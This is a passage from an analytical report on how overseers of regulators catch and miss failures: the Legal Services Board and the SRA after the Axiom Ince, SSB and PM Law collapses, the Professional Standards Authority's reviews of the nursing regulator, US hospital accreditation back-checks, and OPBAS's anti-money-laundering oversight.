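- **January 2023.** In a transitional assessment, the LSB rated the SRA's assurance "sufficient" on four standards and "partial" on enforcement. It also found that regulators in general had a problem with how proactively they supervised.
- **June 2023.** SRA staff told their board that they had rated the SRA green on all 20 characteristics. "Overall, we believe we are in a good place," they wrote in the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Legal Services Board Regulatory Performance Assessment 2023* (2023).
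- **August to October 2023.** The SRA suspended three directors of Axiom Ince and then closed the firm.
- **February 2024.** The LSB gave the SRA two green ratings, which meant, as the Law Gazette reported, that its performance raised "no concerns".

The LSB said it had assessed only the period up to May 2023. It had also postponed the standard that covered enforcement until the next assessment. The SRA's one amber rating therefore disappeared from its latest results, although the LSB had not judged that enforcement had improved. The LSB praised the way the SRA identified "higher risk areas", according to Legal Futures' *Biggest and smallest regulators top LSB performance assessment*, but also told the SRA to be more candid with it about risks.

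The cut-off date explains why the assessment left out the collapse, but it does little to excuse missing the weaknesses behind it. A later review criticised how the SRA had acted before it closed the firm, and during some of those months the LSB was assessing whether the SRA's approach to regulation was effective. The LSB mostly missed what the SRA had missed, as in the theoretical case of an overseer that relies on the regulator's own reports.

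The LSB did better with the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers. It reviewed the board's leadership in 2021, gave the board the worst ratings of any regulator in January 2023 and obtained voluntary undertakings from it in 2025. The board's best-known fault was that it took too long to investigate complaints. An overseer can detect such delays without a site visit because they show up in figures that a regulator already reports. Although the LSB identified the problems early, the board was still missing its targets in 2025.

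The clearest success was at the Costs Lawyer Standards Board, which regulates about 700 specialists in legal costs. In 2020 it still had nine outcomes to meet from the previous year. It changed its disciplinary rules and published its board papers, among other things, and by 2021 it met all 27 outcomes. Paper-based oversight seems quite good at getting a small regulator to adopt proper procedures.

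### Three collapses

Axiom was a small London firm that grew quickly in 2023 by buying larger ones, including the shipping-law specialist Ince. Estimates of the missing client money range from £60 million, according to the Legal Services Board (LSB), to about £66 million, in New Law Journal's *Lawyers' regulators fail report card* (2025). The LSB hired Carson McDowell, a Belfast law firm, to examine what the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had done before the closure, and the firm concluded that the SRA had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently. The review found failures in how the SRA supervised high-risk firms and protected client funds, according to the LSB's *Major legal regulators fall short in latest performance assessment*.

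SSB Group brought no-win, no-fee claims over badly installed cavity wall insulation. After it collapsed, many clients faced large bills for their opponents' legal costs. Carson McDowell found that the SRA had repeatedly mishandled concerns about the firm.

PM Law, a group of firms based in Sheffield, collapsed in February 2026. The LSB estimated that about £100 million of client money was lost at PM Law and Axiom Ince combined. It prompted the SRA to commission the law firm Jenner & Block to investigate. Rose (2026) reported in *SRA review lays bare missed opportunities to act earlier on PM Law* that, long before the collapse, the SRA had the information it needed to act but had not brought together what its departments knew. This looks more like poor organisation than capture.

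Most of the dates below come from the Legal Services Board's published record of its enforcement work.

| | Axiom Ince | SSB Group | PM Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm collapsed | October 2023 | January 2024 | February 2026 |
| Review announced | 19 December 2023 | 12 April 2024 | By early May 2026 |
| Review published | 29 October 2024 | 16 October 2025 | 3 September 2026 |
| Sanction on the SRA | Directions, 27 May 2025 | Censure and targets, 5 March 2026 | More targets planned |
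| Time from collapse to sanction | About 20 months | About 26 months | No sanction by September 2026 |

Carson McDowell's work on Axiom Ince took ten of the 20 months. The LSB sent its warning notice a month after the report, and the exchange of arguments and advice took another six months. The SSB review took 18 months, during which the LSB revised the review's scope to reflect the Axiom Ince findings.

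The SRA used its chances to object. It did not accept all of Carson McDowell's findings on Axiom Ince. It was also wary of the LSB's wider ambitions, and told the LSB in February 2025 that its plans should not duplicate the work of frontline regulators. Both the SRA and the Law Society sent the LSB written representations on the warning notice, and both wrote again in May 2025 after the LSB issued revised directions in April. Some of the delay therefore came from following a fair procedure, which the SRA would expect to give a solicitor too. But the SRA went on supervising thousands of firms, and had no formal duty to change how it supervised them until the directions arrived.

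On 31 March 2025 the LSB finally rated the SRA "insufficient" on operational delivery and "partial" on its other two standards. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Legal Services Board (LSB) Performance assessment update* (2025) lists the main reasons as the Axiom Ince review, the collapse of SSB and problems with the solicitors' qualifying exam. By then the LSB was repeating in its annual assessment what Carson McDowell had established five months earlier.

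Carson McDowell found what the ratings had missed because it reconstructed what the SRA knew about a particular firm and what the SRA did next. The LSB could probably have commissioned a smaller review of this kind before any firm collapsed, for example by asking outside lawyers to go through the SRA's files on ten firms that were growing quickly by acquisition. The sample might not have included Axiom, but the lawyers would still have had a reasonable chance of finding that the SRA did not connect its own warnings, because that weakness was not confined to one firm.

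### The 2026 audit of the SRA

The Axiom Ince directions gave the SRA a year to improve its governance, risk handling and supervision, including its supervision of mergers and client money. Shortly before the deadline, the LSB asked the SRA to commission an independent audit of its compliance. The Berkeley Partnership, a consultancy, did the audit, and the SRA published the result with the PM Law review in September 2026.

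The SRA had divided the work into 60 steps. The auditors judged that it had completed 48 and partly completed five, while the other seven were not yet due or depended on someone else's approval. But they found that the effectiveness of the new processes was "not yet fully evidenced", as Rose (2026) reported in *Oversight regulator steps up pressure on SRA in wake of PM Law*. The auditors could not show that the SRA was spotting risks sooner or intervening earlier.

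The Legal Services Board (LSB) treated the 48 completed steps as progress but not as compliance. In *LSB intensifies action to improve SRA performance and protect consumers*, it announced that it would keep the directions in force, set more targets and require more frequent independent checks on whether the reforms were working. It was also "disappointed" with the leadership of the SRA's board. The SRA accepted that the PM Law review had made the remaining changes more urgent.

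This was a much better use of an audit than the earlier ratings, because the LSB asked what had changed for clients as well as which documents the SRA had written. Neither the audit nor the PM Law review shows much sign of leniency, although the SRA commissioned both, and auditors may go easy on a body that chose them.

PM Law is not a clean test of whether directions work, because the firm collapsed about eight months after the LSB issued them, when the SRA still had more than three months to comply. It is more damaging that Jenner & Block found weaknesses similar to those in the Axiom Ince case, some of which the SRA had known about since 2023. In November 2026 the SRA proposed a strategy for 2027–30 under which it would supervise risks from firms and the wider market as well as individual solicitors (Rose, 2026, *SRA sets out plan for "comprehensive regulatory supervision function"*).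 Pressure from the LSB probably contributed to this, although £100 million of losses might have prompted it anyway.

### What Richard Lloyd found

The Ministry of Justice published Richard Lloyd's review of the LSB on 13 July 2026. Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, ran a four-week call for evidence, held interviews and workshops, and made visits. He tested his conclusions at two meetings with a panel of critics.

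A review of this kind mostly collects opinions. Many of the people consulted work for regulators that the LSB assesses, or for professions that fund it through a levy, which gives them reasons to want less oversight. Lloyd also attributes views to "some" or "several" stakeholders without giving numbers. But his central criticism fits the dates of the ratings and the collapses, which are not matters of opinion.

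*The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* concludes that the LSB had "lost its way in recent years". The LSB had spread a small staff over too many priorities, including policy work that ministers or frontline regulators were better placed to do. Its oversight of regulators fell short of what Parliament could reasonably expect, which left clients less well protected.

Lloyd faulted the assessments for relying on proxy measures, such as how quickly a regulator worked, whether it followed standards, the quality of its decisions and its internal governance. A regulator could do well on all of these without reducing harm to clients. The assessments identified some weaknesses at the SRA but did not convey how serious the problem was. Some people Lloyd consulted thought the LSB had then moved too abruptly from reassurance to its strongest enforcement tools.

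Lloyd wanted the LSB to concentrate on outcomes. This is sensible for common problems such as poor service, where complaints provide plenty of data. It works less well for large frauds, which are rare enough that a badly run regulator can go years without one. The SRA's recent outcomes might have looked fine in 2022. The quality of a regulator's decisions is arguably the most useful measure on Lloyd's list of proxies, if the overseer reads a sample of the decisions rather than the regulator's description of them.

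He also welcomed a move towards "earned autonomy", which means lighter reporting for regulators that perform well. But on the ratings published up to February 2024, the SRA would have been among the first to earn it. Lloyd insisted that the LSB must step in early when it sees a risk, but an overseer that collects less information from its highest-rated regulators is less likely to discover that a rating was wrong. The LSB could avoid this problem by exempting those regulators from paperwork while continuing to spot-check their files.

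The LSB's budget was £5.7 million in 2025–26, and Lloyd expected the LSB to improve without more money. The fund that compensates solicitors' clients costs about £40 million a year, and that cost is rising. If the LSB prevented one loss the size of Axiom Ince's every ten years or so, it would save clients and solicitors about as much as it costs. Nobody has shown that it has prevented such a loss, though a collapse that never happened would be hard to identify.

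Lloyd's terms of reference did not allow him to consider whether the LSB should exist, so his recommendations for improving it are not evidence that a second tier is worth keeping.

The LSB's chair, Monisha Shah, accepted its share of responsibility for the failure to protect clients. In the LSB's response (Legal Services Board, 2026), she promised to separate its enforcement and oversight work from its policy work and to replace its ten-year sector-wide strategy with a three-year one. On 5 November the government accepted all of Lloyd's recommendations and announced a comprehensive review of legal regulation, including its structure. Lloyd had wanted a new framework ready by 2029, but ministers would not "fully commit" to that date (Rose, 2026, *Government backs "comprehensive review" of legal services regulation*).

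### A narrower overseer or a single regulator?

The Law Society wants to keep the LSB but have it do less. Its *Legal Services Board public bodies review* (2026) asks the LSB to focus on its core oversight role, with a clear plan for concentrating on the greatest risks. The Law Society has an interest in a less ambitious LSB, since its members help to pay for the LSB. Still, it warned in 2022 against self-reporting, before any of the three firms collapsed, and that warning has held up well. It showed less foresight in February 2024, when its president welcomed the SRA's good ratings, though he said the LSB should revisit them if the Axiom Ince review found failings.

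In 2020 Stephen Mayson, a legal academic, proposed replacing both tiers with a single regulator that would base its rules on the risks of each legal activity, whoever carries it out. Regulation now depends largely on professional titles, so someone who writes wills without being a lawyer may have no regulator. The Legal Services Consumer Panel, which represents clients' interests, had argued for a single regulator in 2013, as had the LSB itself.

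MPs on the Commons Justice Committee took a similar view on 19 November 2026, describing the LSB as an "underpowered oversight regulator" trying to hold eight regulators to account. They suggested that a single regulator could make the system simpler (Rose, 2026, *Justice committee backs major legal regulation reform*). The Bar Council opposes a merger. Its chair, Kirsty Brimelow, argued that the public has confidence in professional titles and that a merger would disperse the expertise of specialist regulators (Rose, 2026, *Mixed response to government review of legal services regulation*). CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, supports reform.

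When the LSB missed the problems at the SRA in 2022 and 2023, it could already demand documents, commission reviews and issue directions, but it did not know that it needed to. A stronger power to fine or dismiss would have made no difference until someone looked at the files. It is fair to call the LSB underpowered in its budget and its influence over who runs the SRA, but that doesn't explain why it missed these problems.

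The strongest arguments for a single regulator are that it would close the gaps between regulators and reduce the confusion they cause for clients. The argument that it would detect failures better is weaker, because Axiom Ince, SSB and PM Law were all solicitors' firms, and the SRA was already the only regulator supervising them. The SRA and the Bar Standards Board together regulate more than 90 per cent of legal professionals, so a merged body would probably inherit most of its staff, systems and habits from the SRA. It would also have no LSB above it to commission a review like Carson McDowell's. Parliament could give that task to the National Audit Office or require regular outside reviews of the regulator's files, which would preserve the most useful part of the second tier without a permanent board.

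## What do health overseers catch and miss?

The Legal Services Board mostly assessed how a regulator worked and seldom looked at individual decisions. Britain's Professional Standards Authority examines both at ten health and social care regulators. In the United States, the federal Medicare agency sends a second team of inspectors into some of the hospitals that a private accreditor has just inspected.

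### From Bristol to 18 standards

Between 1991 and 1995, the Bristol Royal Infirmary lost 30 to 35 more babies after heart surgery than a typical unit would have. An anaesthetist there, Stephen Bolsin, had raised concerns for years. In 2001 a public inquiry under Ian Kennedy recommended a new body to oversee the professional regulators. Parliament created it the following year, and it has been called the Professional Standards Authority since 2012. The Authority's *Parliamentary Bulletin* (2026) gives its purpose as keeping professional regulation focused on protecting the public.

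The authority judges each regulator against 18 standards and marks each standard "met" or "not met". Five are general, two cover guidance for professionals, two cover education, four cover registration and five cover fitness to practise (the disciplinary process). Each regulator normally gets a full review every three years and a shorter monitoring report in the years between.

On average, the regulators met 89 per cent of the standards in the reviews published in 2025/26, according to the Professional Standards Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/2026* (2026). Seven of the ten failed Standard 15, mainly because they took too long over disciplinary cases. An overseer of many regulators is well placed to notice that they share a fault, which probably has causes beyond bad management at each one.

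The authority can also alert other regulators to a problem found at one of them. In October 2025 it learned that some doctors with restrictions on their practice abroad were working without restriction in Britain. It took this up with the General Medical Council (GMC) and then asked other regulators how they handled the same risk.

### Appealing lenient decisions

When a disciplinary panel makes a final decision about a nurse or doctor, the regulator sends it to the authority, which can appeal to a court if it thinks the outcome does not protect the public. Capsticks' *Professional Standards Authority* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which the authority argued that a 12-month suspension for a doctor's sexual misconduct was too lenient and that striking the doctor off was the only reasonable sanction.

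Very few decisions get that far:

| Stage | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions received | 2,230 | 2,213 |
| Initial reviews | 1,216 | 1,404 |
| Detailed reviews | 70 | 93 |
| Decisions discussed at a meeting | 43 | 52 |
| Appeals lodged | 21 | 35 |

In 2025/26 the authority closed 846 cases without a review, usually because the panel had already removed the person from the register or imposed another restriction that left no concern about public safety. Of the 24 appeals concluded that year, the authority won or settled 21, lost one and withdrew two.

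This is a good record, and unlike most overseers, the authority can change the result of a particular case. But the success rate only shows that the authority chooses its appeals well. The courts see only the cases it brings, so the rate can't show how many lenient decisions the authority missed.

The authority's appeals also correct only decisions that were too lenient. A nurse who thinks a panel was too harsh has to appeal herself, and nurses and midwives opened 29 such appeals in 2025/26. The authority can appeal only after a final decision, and most complaints end much earlier. In 2025 the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) received 7,048 referrals and made 711 final decisions at hearings. The authority cannot appeal when the NMC closes a complaint at the first stage, though it can audit a sample of the files.

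### Seventeen out of eighteen

The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) is the largest of the ten regulators, with about 868,000 people on its register. On 5 September 2023 the Professional Standards Authority announced that the NMC had met 17 of the 18 standards (*The PSA publishes its review of the Nursing and Midwifery Council's performance*, 2023). The NMC had also met 17 in each of the three previous years, and it missed Standard 15 every time. The authority's *Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) Performance Review* for that year, one of the shorter monitoring reports, quoted another organisation's praise for the NMC's openness.

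Three weeks later The Independent published a senior whistleblower's allegations about the NMC, including claims that staff accused of serious sexual, physical and racial abuse could go on working on hospital wards. It also revealed that a secret report had warned of a "culture of fear" inside the NMC the year before. In *Report into Nursing and Midwifery Council’s handling of concerns raised*, which the NMC commissioned, McLynn found that the whistleblower had raised concerns internally since at least 2019.

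Outside reviews supported some of the allegations better than others. In July 2024 Nazir Afzal, a former chief prosecutor, and the consultancy Rise Associates reported racism, bullying and safeguarding failures at the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC). The BBC's *Nurse regulator condemned over toxic culture* reports that good nurses spent years under investigation over minor issues while some bad ones escaped sanction. But the NMC's *Independent historical reviews to inform ongoing NMC improvement* (2025) reports that two barristers re-examined 20 disputed cases and agreed with the outcome in 19. They also found that the NMC's guidance on misconduct in private life was unclear and that staff often applied it too restrictively. So the high ratings hid how badly the NMC was run, but perhaps not many wrong decisions.

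Something similar had happened in 2018. The authority published a critical review of how the NMC had dealt with midwives at Morecambe Bay, where mothers and babies had died. A month later it found that the NMC met 23 of the 24 standards then in use, according to Nursing in Practice's *NMC meets 23 out of 24 standards of good regulation says watchdog*. The review traced individual cases through the NMC's files, as Carson McDowell later did at the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and its findings were much less favourable than the score.

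### What the authority did next

The authority met the whistleblower in October 2023. In a statement the following March (*PSA statement on whistleblower’s concern about NMC’s fitness to practise backlogs*, 2024), it reserved the right to investigate for itself but said it would monitor the investigations the NMC had commissioned. It then postponed its annual review, due by September 2024, to take their results into account. The review appeared in June 2025, before two of the three investigations had reported.

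Waiting avoided duplicated work, but it made the overseer's timetable depend on that of the body it was examining. For most of the two years after the scandal, the NMC's latest published score was 17 out of 18.

Afzal and Rise recommended that the authority look in depth at randomly selected cases from every stage of the NMC's process. In its reply (*PSA responds to publication of Independent Culture Review of the NMC*, 2024), the authority agreed to monitor the NMC more closely and to consider how to spot such problems earlier. At the government's request, it set up and chaired an Independent Oversight Group to follow the NMC's reforms.

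The Nursing and Midwifery Council scored 11 out of 18 in June 2025. The Professional Standards Authority's *Nursing and Midwifery Council Performance Review* for that period drew heavily on the findings of Afzal and Rise. The authority's own sample of case files had raised no serious concerns about routine decisions.

For its next review, the Professional Standards Authority focused its audit on risky cases. Staff looked briefly at 196 cases that the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) had closed early, most of them chosen at random, and picked out 42 with warning signs such as alleged criminal offences or sexual misconduct. They concluded that the NMC had wrongly closed six of the 42, including four that involved drink driving, and the NMC agreed. *Nursing and Midwifery Council Performance Review* (2026) reports this as 14 per cent of the 42 cases. The share among all early closures is probably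 lower, because the auditors selected cases with warning signs. Six out of 196 is about 3 per cent, though the true figure would be higher if some of the other 154 cases were also wrongly closed.

### Who found the problems first?

In that review, which appeared in May 2026, the NMC met only nine standards. The problems it covers came to light in very different ways:

| Problem | How it came to light |
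|---|---|
| Staff skipped a required check on applicants' convictions and health for 12 years | An NMC employee spoke up, and the NMC told the authority in February 2026 |
| A nursing course at Southampton Solent University lacked 1,520 of 2,300 required hours of theory | By accident, when the university sent the NMC conflicting documents |
| Alleged fraud in obtaining Romanian nursing qualifications | An anonymous tip to the NMC in 2024; the authority heard of it from another organisation in 2026 |
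| Disciplinary cases took too long | Figures that the NMC sends the authority every quarter |
| The NMC closed some complaints too early | The authority's audit of case files |
| Three people whom panels had struck off could still work while an appeal was possible | The authority raised the cases with the NMC |

The authority did best where it had numbers or files to read. It also deserves some credit on education. After a shortfall in practice hours at the University of Brighton, it criticised the NMC for relying on universities' reports about themselves, and the Southampton Solent case showed that this criticism was right. But the authority relied on the NMC's own reports in much the same way.

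NMC guidance required staff to pass high-risk or borderline declarations to an assistant registrar, a senior official, but for 12 years they often did not. The authority marked all four registration standards as met in 2023, years after the failure began. In its latest review, it checked 50 entries on the public register and found only inconsistent wording. A register entry shows that a nurse may practise, but not who made that decision or whether they followed the rules.

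The NMC had to review 18,060 applications and found 15 people who should not have been on the register, according to Newswav's *Scandal hit nursing regulator still failing to address problems*. Harmful mistakes were rare, at about one in 1,200 applications. If the authority had checked whether the nurses in 50 random applications were safe to practise, it would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the 15. It would have been much more likely to find mistakes by checking whether an assistant registrar had signed off the cases that needed it, because staff had broken that rule far more often. This supports checking procedures, provided the overseer checks them in real files and not in the manual.

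### Did the nursing regulator improve?

The drop from 11 standards met to nine overstates how much the NMC deteriorated in 2025, because one of the new failures was largely due to the old registration fault. The earlier scores of 17 were too generous for the same reason.

The clearest improvement was in screening, the first look at a complaint, where the median time fell from 13 weeks to five in a year. But more cases were waiting at the investigation stage, and the median case that reached a hearing still took 145 weeks from start to finish. That was down from 151 weeks a year earlier but well above the 80 weeks in 2018/19, when the NMC last met Standard 15. Staff may also have screened complaints faster by closing some that they should have kept open. The audit raises this possibility but cannot confirm it or rule it out, because the previous year's sample was not aimed at risky cases.

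The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) has since reported better results. In *New NMC accelerates change and improvement* (2026), it says it now resolves about 74 per cent of disciplinary cases within 15 months, its best figure since late 2020. It also credits a new culture of speaking up for the discovery of the registration failure. That is plausible, since an employee did come forward, and it means a reforming regulator can look worse for a while as its failures come to light.

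The Independent Oversight Group closed in November 2026 after progress on culture and governance. The authority still saw significant problems with disciplinary cases (Fitness to Practise News, *NMC exits Independent Oversight Group scrutiny phase*, 2026). In the same week, unions and health organisations warned that the risks in nursing education persisted (Royal College of Nursing, *Risks previously identified by the PSA on the quality assurance of nursing*, 2026).

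Better leadership probably explains more of the change than the authority's reviews do. The press and the whistleblower had forced the NMC to act, and after the scandal it replaced its chair, its chief executive and nearly all of its senior team. The authority did use its reviews to keep up the pressure. When the NMC said it had completed 27 of 37 recommended actions, the authority replied that it needed stronger evidence.

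### More information, but from whom?

The authority has little power over a regulator as a whole. It told MPs in a letter (*Regulatory performance of the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC)*, 2026) that the law doesn't let it make regulators act on its reports. It can write to ministers and parliamentary committees, and it had been writing to them about the NMC's delays since September 2022.

The authority cannot compel regulators to hand over documents either. In 2025 the NMC paid the consultancy PwC to examine its disciplinary process, and the authority asked for the report several times. The NMC first refused without giving a reason, then said the report was commercially sensitive, and later said there was no report, only a very detailed set of slides. It has since admitted that it handled the request badly.

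In March 2026 the government began consulting on new legislation for the GMC that would let the Professional Standards Authority require information and challenge interim orders, which restrict a professional while an investigation continues. The government has promised to reform the NMC's legislation during this Parliament, so the new rules may apply to the GMC, which did not withhold such information, before they apply to the NMC. The authority supports both powers. The Health and Care Professions Council, which it oversees, broadly backed the reforms but raised concerns about how the authority would gather evidence (HCPC, 2026).

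A power to demand documents would have settled the argument over the PwC slides, but it would not have exposed the registration failure, because nobody at the authority knew there was anything to ask for.

The authority has also rewritten its standards. The new ones took effect in July 2026 and put more weight on governance and on whether professionals remain suitable throughout their careers. The old standards concentrated on functions such as registration and discipline, which partly explains how a regulator with a frightened staff could score 17. Whether the new standards catch more problems will depend largely on the evidence the authority accepts. A confidential staff survey would be harder to fake than a culture plan, which a regulator can write in a few weeks, and staff knew about both the culture and the skipped checks long before the overseer did.

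### Inspecting the same hospital twice

American hospitals must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, will pay them. A state agency can inspect the hospital, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor, most often the Joint Commission. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, approves the accreditors. The arrangement resembles the EU's notified bodies for medical devices, but with regular back-checks, which CMS calls validation surveys:

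1. The accreditor inspects a hospital and records any serious faults.
2. CMS picks a sample of these hospitals, and state inspectors carry out their own full inspection within 60 days.
3. CMS compares the two sets of findings. It looks for serious faults that only the state inspectors recorded, and considers whether they were probably there during the first visit.
4. It counts the hospitals where the accreditor missed at least one such fault and divides by the number of hospitals in the sample. The result is the disparity rate.

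An accreditor's measured miss rate depends heavily on the denominator. In a 2004 report, the US Government Accountability Office looked at 500 hospitals that both the Joint Commission, an accreditor, and state agencies had inspected. State inspectors found serious faults at 157, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123. Dividing 123 by all 500 hospitals gives a disparity rate of 25 per cent, but dividing by the 157 with serious faults gives a miss rate of 78 per cent. The Accountability Office recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services change how it measures missed faults.

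In the mid-2010s CMS reported hospital disparity rates of around 40 per cent, based on roughly 100 repeated inspections a year. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so a small change from one year to the next means little. The pandemic interrupted the series in March 2020, when CMS suspended most routine inspections.

For years, CMS's rules treated a 20 per cent rate as a sign that an accreditor needed closer review. The Joint Commission kept its approval throughout. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2017 that about 350 hospitals kept their Joint Commission accreditation in 2014 while violating Medicare's requirements.

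### Why a high disparity rate is hard to interpret

Changes at a hospital over 60 days may explain some of the faults that accreditors missed, but not all. In that time a nurse may leave, or someone may prop open a fire door. But many of the missed faults concerned the building itself, such as its fire protection, and a missing sprinkler was almost certainly missing two months earlier.

Accreditors have also used their own standards and methods, while state inspectors follow Medicare's manual. If one team calls a fault serious and the other records it as minor, the fault adds to the disparity rate even though both teams saw it.

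Even two equally good teams would disagree quite often. Suppose each finds half of a hospital's serious faults and their errors are independent. If the hospital has one fault, the chance that the accreditor misses it and the state inspectors find it is 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5). If it has two, the chance of this happening at least once is 44 per cent. So a disparity rate of 40 per cent does not prove that accreditors are worse than state inspectors, because two equally mediocre teams could produce it.

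CMS could look into this by counting the faults that accreditors found and state inspectors did not, which the disparity rate leaves out. The count would be rough, because hospitals fix some faults between the two visits.

### Changes to the American system

Congress wrote the Joint Commission's right to accredit hospitals for Medicare into statute, so CMS could not take it away. Congress ended this privilege in 2008. In 2018, CMS began to publish accreditors' performance data and to test having state inspectors watch the accreditor's team at work instead of inspecting the hospital themselves afterwards.

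In February 2024 CMS proposed a rule that would make this direct observation a regular part of its checks. The rule would also require accreditors to adopt Medicare's conditions as their minimum standards and use inspection methods closer to those of the states. Accreditors with poor results would have to publish an improvement plan, and all would face limits on selling advice to the hospitals they inspect.

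Direct observation would remove the problem of timing and spare hospitals a second inspection. But an accreditor's team will probably be more careful than usual with state inspectors in the room. It seems best to use both methods, with observation to compare how the teams work and unannounced repeat inspections to check what accreditors do when they are not being observed.

### Do accredited hospitals have better results?

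In a 2018 study in the *BMJ*, Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected, using records of more than four million Medicare patients. For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2 per cent of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6 per cent at state-inspected hospitals. The difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Death rates after surgery were the same. A slightly smaller share of medical patients at accredited hospitals were readmitted, but patients there rated their experience slightly lower.

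The study is evidence that private accreditation and state inspection are about equally effective. It cannot show whether either is better than no inspection, because every hospital in it was inspected. Hospitals also choose whether to seek accreditation, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that the records don't capture.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) avoided part of this problem by comparing the same hospitals at different times. They found that 7.03 per cent of patients admitted during the week of an unannounced Joint Commission inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals. This suggests that inspections change how staff behave, at least while inspectors are present, though the effect was small. Neither study tested whether back-checks make accreditors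 more careful.

### What each method can see

| Method | What the overseer examines | What it found | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance assessment | A regulator's data, plans and procedures | Long delays, and reliance on universities' own reports | Rules that staff do not follow |
| Appeal of a decision | A panel's decision and the evidence behind it | Sanctions too light to protect the public | Complaints closed early, and penalties that are too harsh |
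| Repeated inspection | The hospital itself | Serious faults that an accreditor had not recorded | Faults that both teams overlook |

An assessment covers the whole organisation cheaply, but the overseer has to take a lot on trust, the weakness that Michael Power's critique of auditing predicts. An appeal examines one case in depth and can correct it, but an overseer can learn little from three dozen appeals a year about the thousands of complaints that never reached a panel. Only the repeated inspection gives an overseer evidence that the frontline body did not produce. It is also the most expensive method per case, and CMS has had trouble turning the results into a fair grade.

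The authority's file audit of the NMC falls between an assessment and a repeated inspection, because the auditors used the NMC's records but reached their own judgement about each case. Such an audit would not help if the NMC's investigators had never collected the important evidence.

An appeal could overturn the health regulator's approval of the hospital triage tool, if somebody sent the decision to the overseer. A repeated test of the tool should be easier to interpret than a second visit to a hospital, because the overseer can test the same version that the regulator tested, which will not have changed in 60 days. The vendor would have to keep a copy of each version, and the regulator would have to record which one it approved.

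## Why is Britain abolishing its overseer of anti-money-laundering supervisors?

In October 2025 the British government decided that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) should directly supervise lawyers' and accountants' compliance with anti-money-laundering rules. The 22 professional bodies that do this now will lose the role, and OPBAS, the office that oversees them, will have no one left to oversee. By most accounts OPBAS had improved the bodies' supervision, but ministers concluded that there were too many supervisors and that the state should do the work.

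### Supervisors that needed their members

Criminals who want to hide where their money came from usually need professional help. RUSI's *Same Risk, Different Letterhead?* gives the example of a sanctioned oligarch's London house being sold through an offshore company. A formation agent registers the company, a solicitor handles the sale and an accountant keeps the books. The law requires all three to check their clients and report suspicions, and a supervisor checks that they do.

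In 2018 the 22 bodies supervised their own members, while the tax authority, HMRC, supervised accountants and formation agents who belonged to none of them. Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, noted in 2021 that the largest body supervised almost 11,000 members and the smallest 17.

Most of the bodies also depended on their members for income, and a member who disliked a strict supervisor could sometimes move to another. HM Treasury's *Post-implementation review of the Oversight of Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering* (2022) reports that OPBAS found on its first round of visits that 92 per cent of accountancy bodies worried about retaining members. Across both professions, 86 per cent of bodies preferred offering support to imposing penalties, and 23 per cent did no supervision.

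The Financial Action Task Force was due to evaluate Britain in 2018. According to RUSI, the approaching visit forced the government to admit that this arrangement was not good enough, and it set up OPBAS inside the FCA in January 2018.

### How OPBAS examines a body

OPBAS can demand information from a body, direct it, censure it and recommend its removal, but it cannot impose fines. The bodies it oversees fund it through a levy, which the government expected to raise about £2 million a year.

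OPBAS grades each body in eight areas, including governance, staff training and enforcement. The four grades run from "ineffective" to "effective", depending on how consistently the body achieves the intended results. According to OPBAS (2026), its latest round covered six bodies between late 2024 and early 2026, and took more than 720 hours of analysis and 5,250 pages of reading. That is about 120 hours per body, or three weeks' work for one person. At that pace OPBAS would need more than four years to assess all 22, although it meets them between assessments.

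OPBAS reads samples of the bodies' case files, which the Legal Services Board does not do for its ratings. It found that some bodies let members choose which client files to submit for review. Another body asked a firm for about 1 per cent of its client risk assessments, then took the firm's word that it had fixed the problems.

One legal body built an AI model to predict which firms were most exposed to money laundering. The model rated every new firm as medium risk because it had too little data on them, and the body thought collecting enough could take two years. New firms were therefore unlikely to get an early inspection. An overseer that checked only whether the body had a risk model would probably have found no problem. OPBAS encouraged the body to sample some new firms anyway.

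As with the file audits of the nursing regulator, though, OPBAS could not see from a file what an inspector had failed to ask.

### From 91 per cent to 14, then 80

The regulations require a "risk-based approach", meaning that a supervisor should spend most of its effort on the members most likely to be involved in money laundering. In its first report in 2019, OPBAS found that 91 per cent of the relevant bodies were not fully applying this approach. A year later the figure was 14 per cent. In 2021 OPBAS reported that 80 per cent had no effective risk-based approach.

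The results got worse because OPBAS changed what it tested, not because the bodies had declined. In the first two reports, it tested technical compliance, meaning whether a body had the policies, staff and procedures that the regulations require. In the third, it tested whether those arrangements worked.

| Area | 2019 report | 2020 report | 2021 report, with the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based approach | 9% fully applied one | 86% | About 20% had an effective one |
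| Supervision | 10% supervised proactively | 86% | 52% used a broad range of tools effectively |
| Senior management | 56% had clear accountability | All | 54% showed effective engagement |
| Information sharing | 48% belonged to sharing schemes | 60% | 68% shared effectively |

A body could pass the first test by sorting its members into high, medium and low risk, and fail the second by ignoring those ratings when it planned its visits. Legal Futures' *“Significant weaknesses” in legal regulators’ approach to money laundering* quotes OPBAS, which saw gaps in the evidence that bodies used their understanding of risk to decide how often to visit members.

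The early scores therefore overstated how well the system worked, though they did reflect some real progress. By 2020 every body had identified the members it was supposed to supervise and was doing at least some supervision. Neither was true in 2018. But a rise from 9 to 86 per cent in one year is about what one would expect when the task is mostly to write things down. OPBAS's test rewarded a "tick box" approach, which OPBAS itself had criticised among the bodies in 2019, as *REGULATORS RAPPED* (Laver, 2019) reported.

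We cannot tell from the fall to 20 per cent whether effectiveness improved or worsened between 2019 and 2021, because nobody had measured it in 2019. OPBAS also chose which bodies to assess in each area according to risk, which may have tilted the 2021 sample towards weaker ones.

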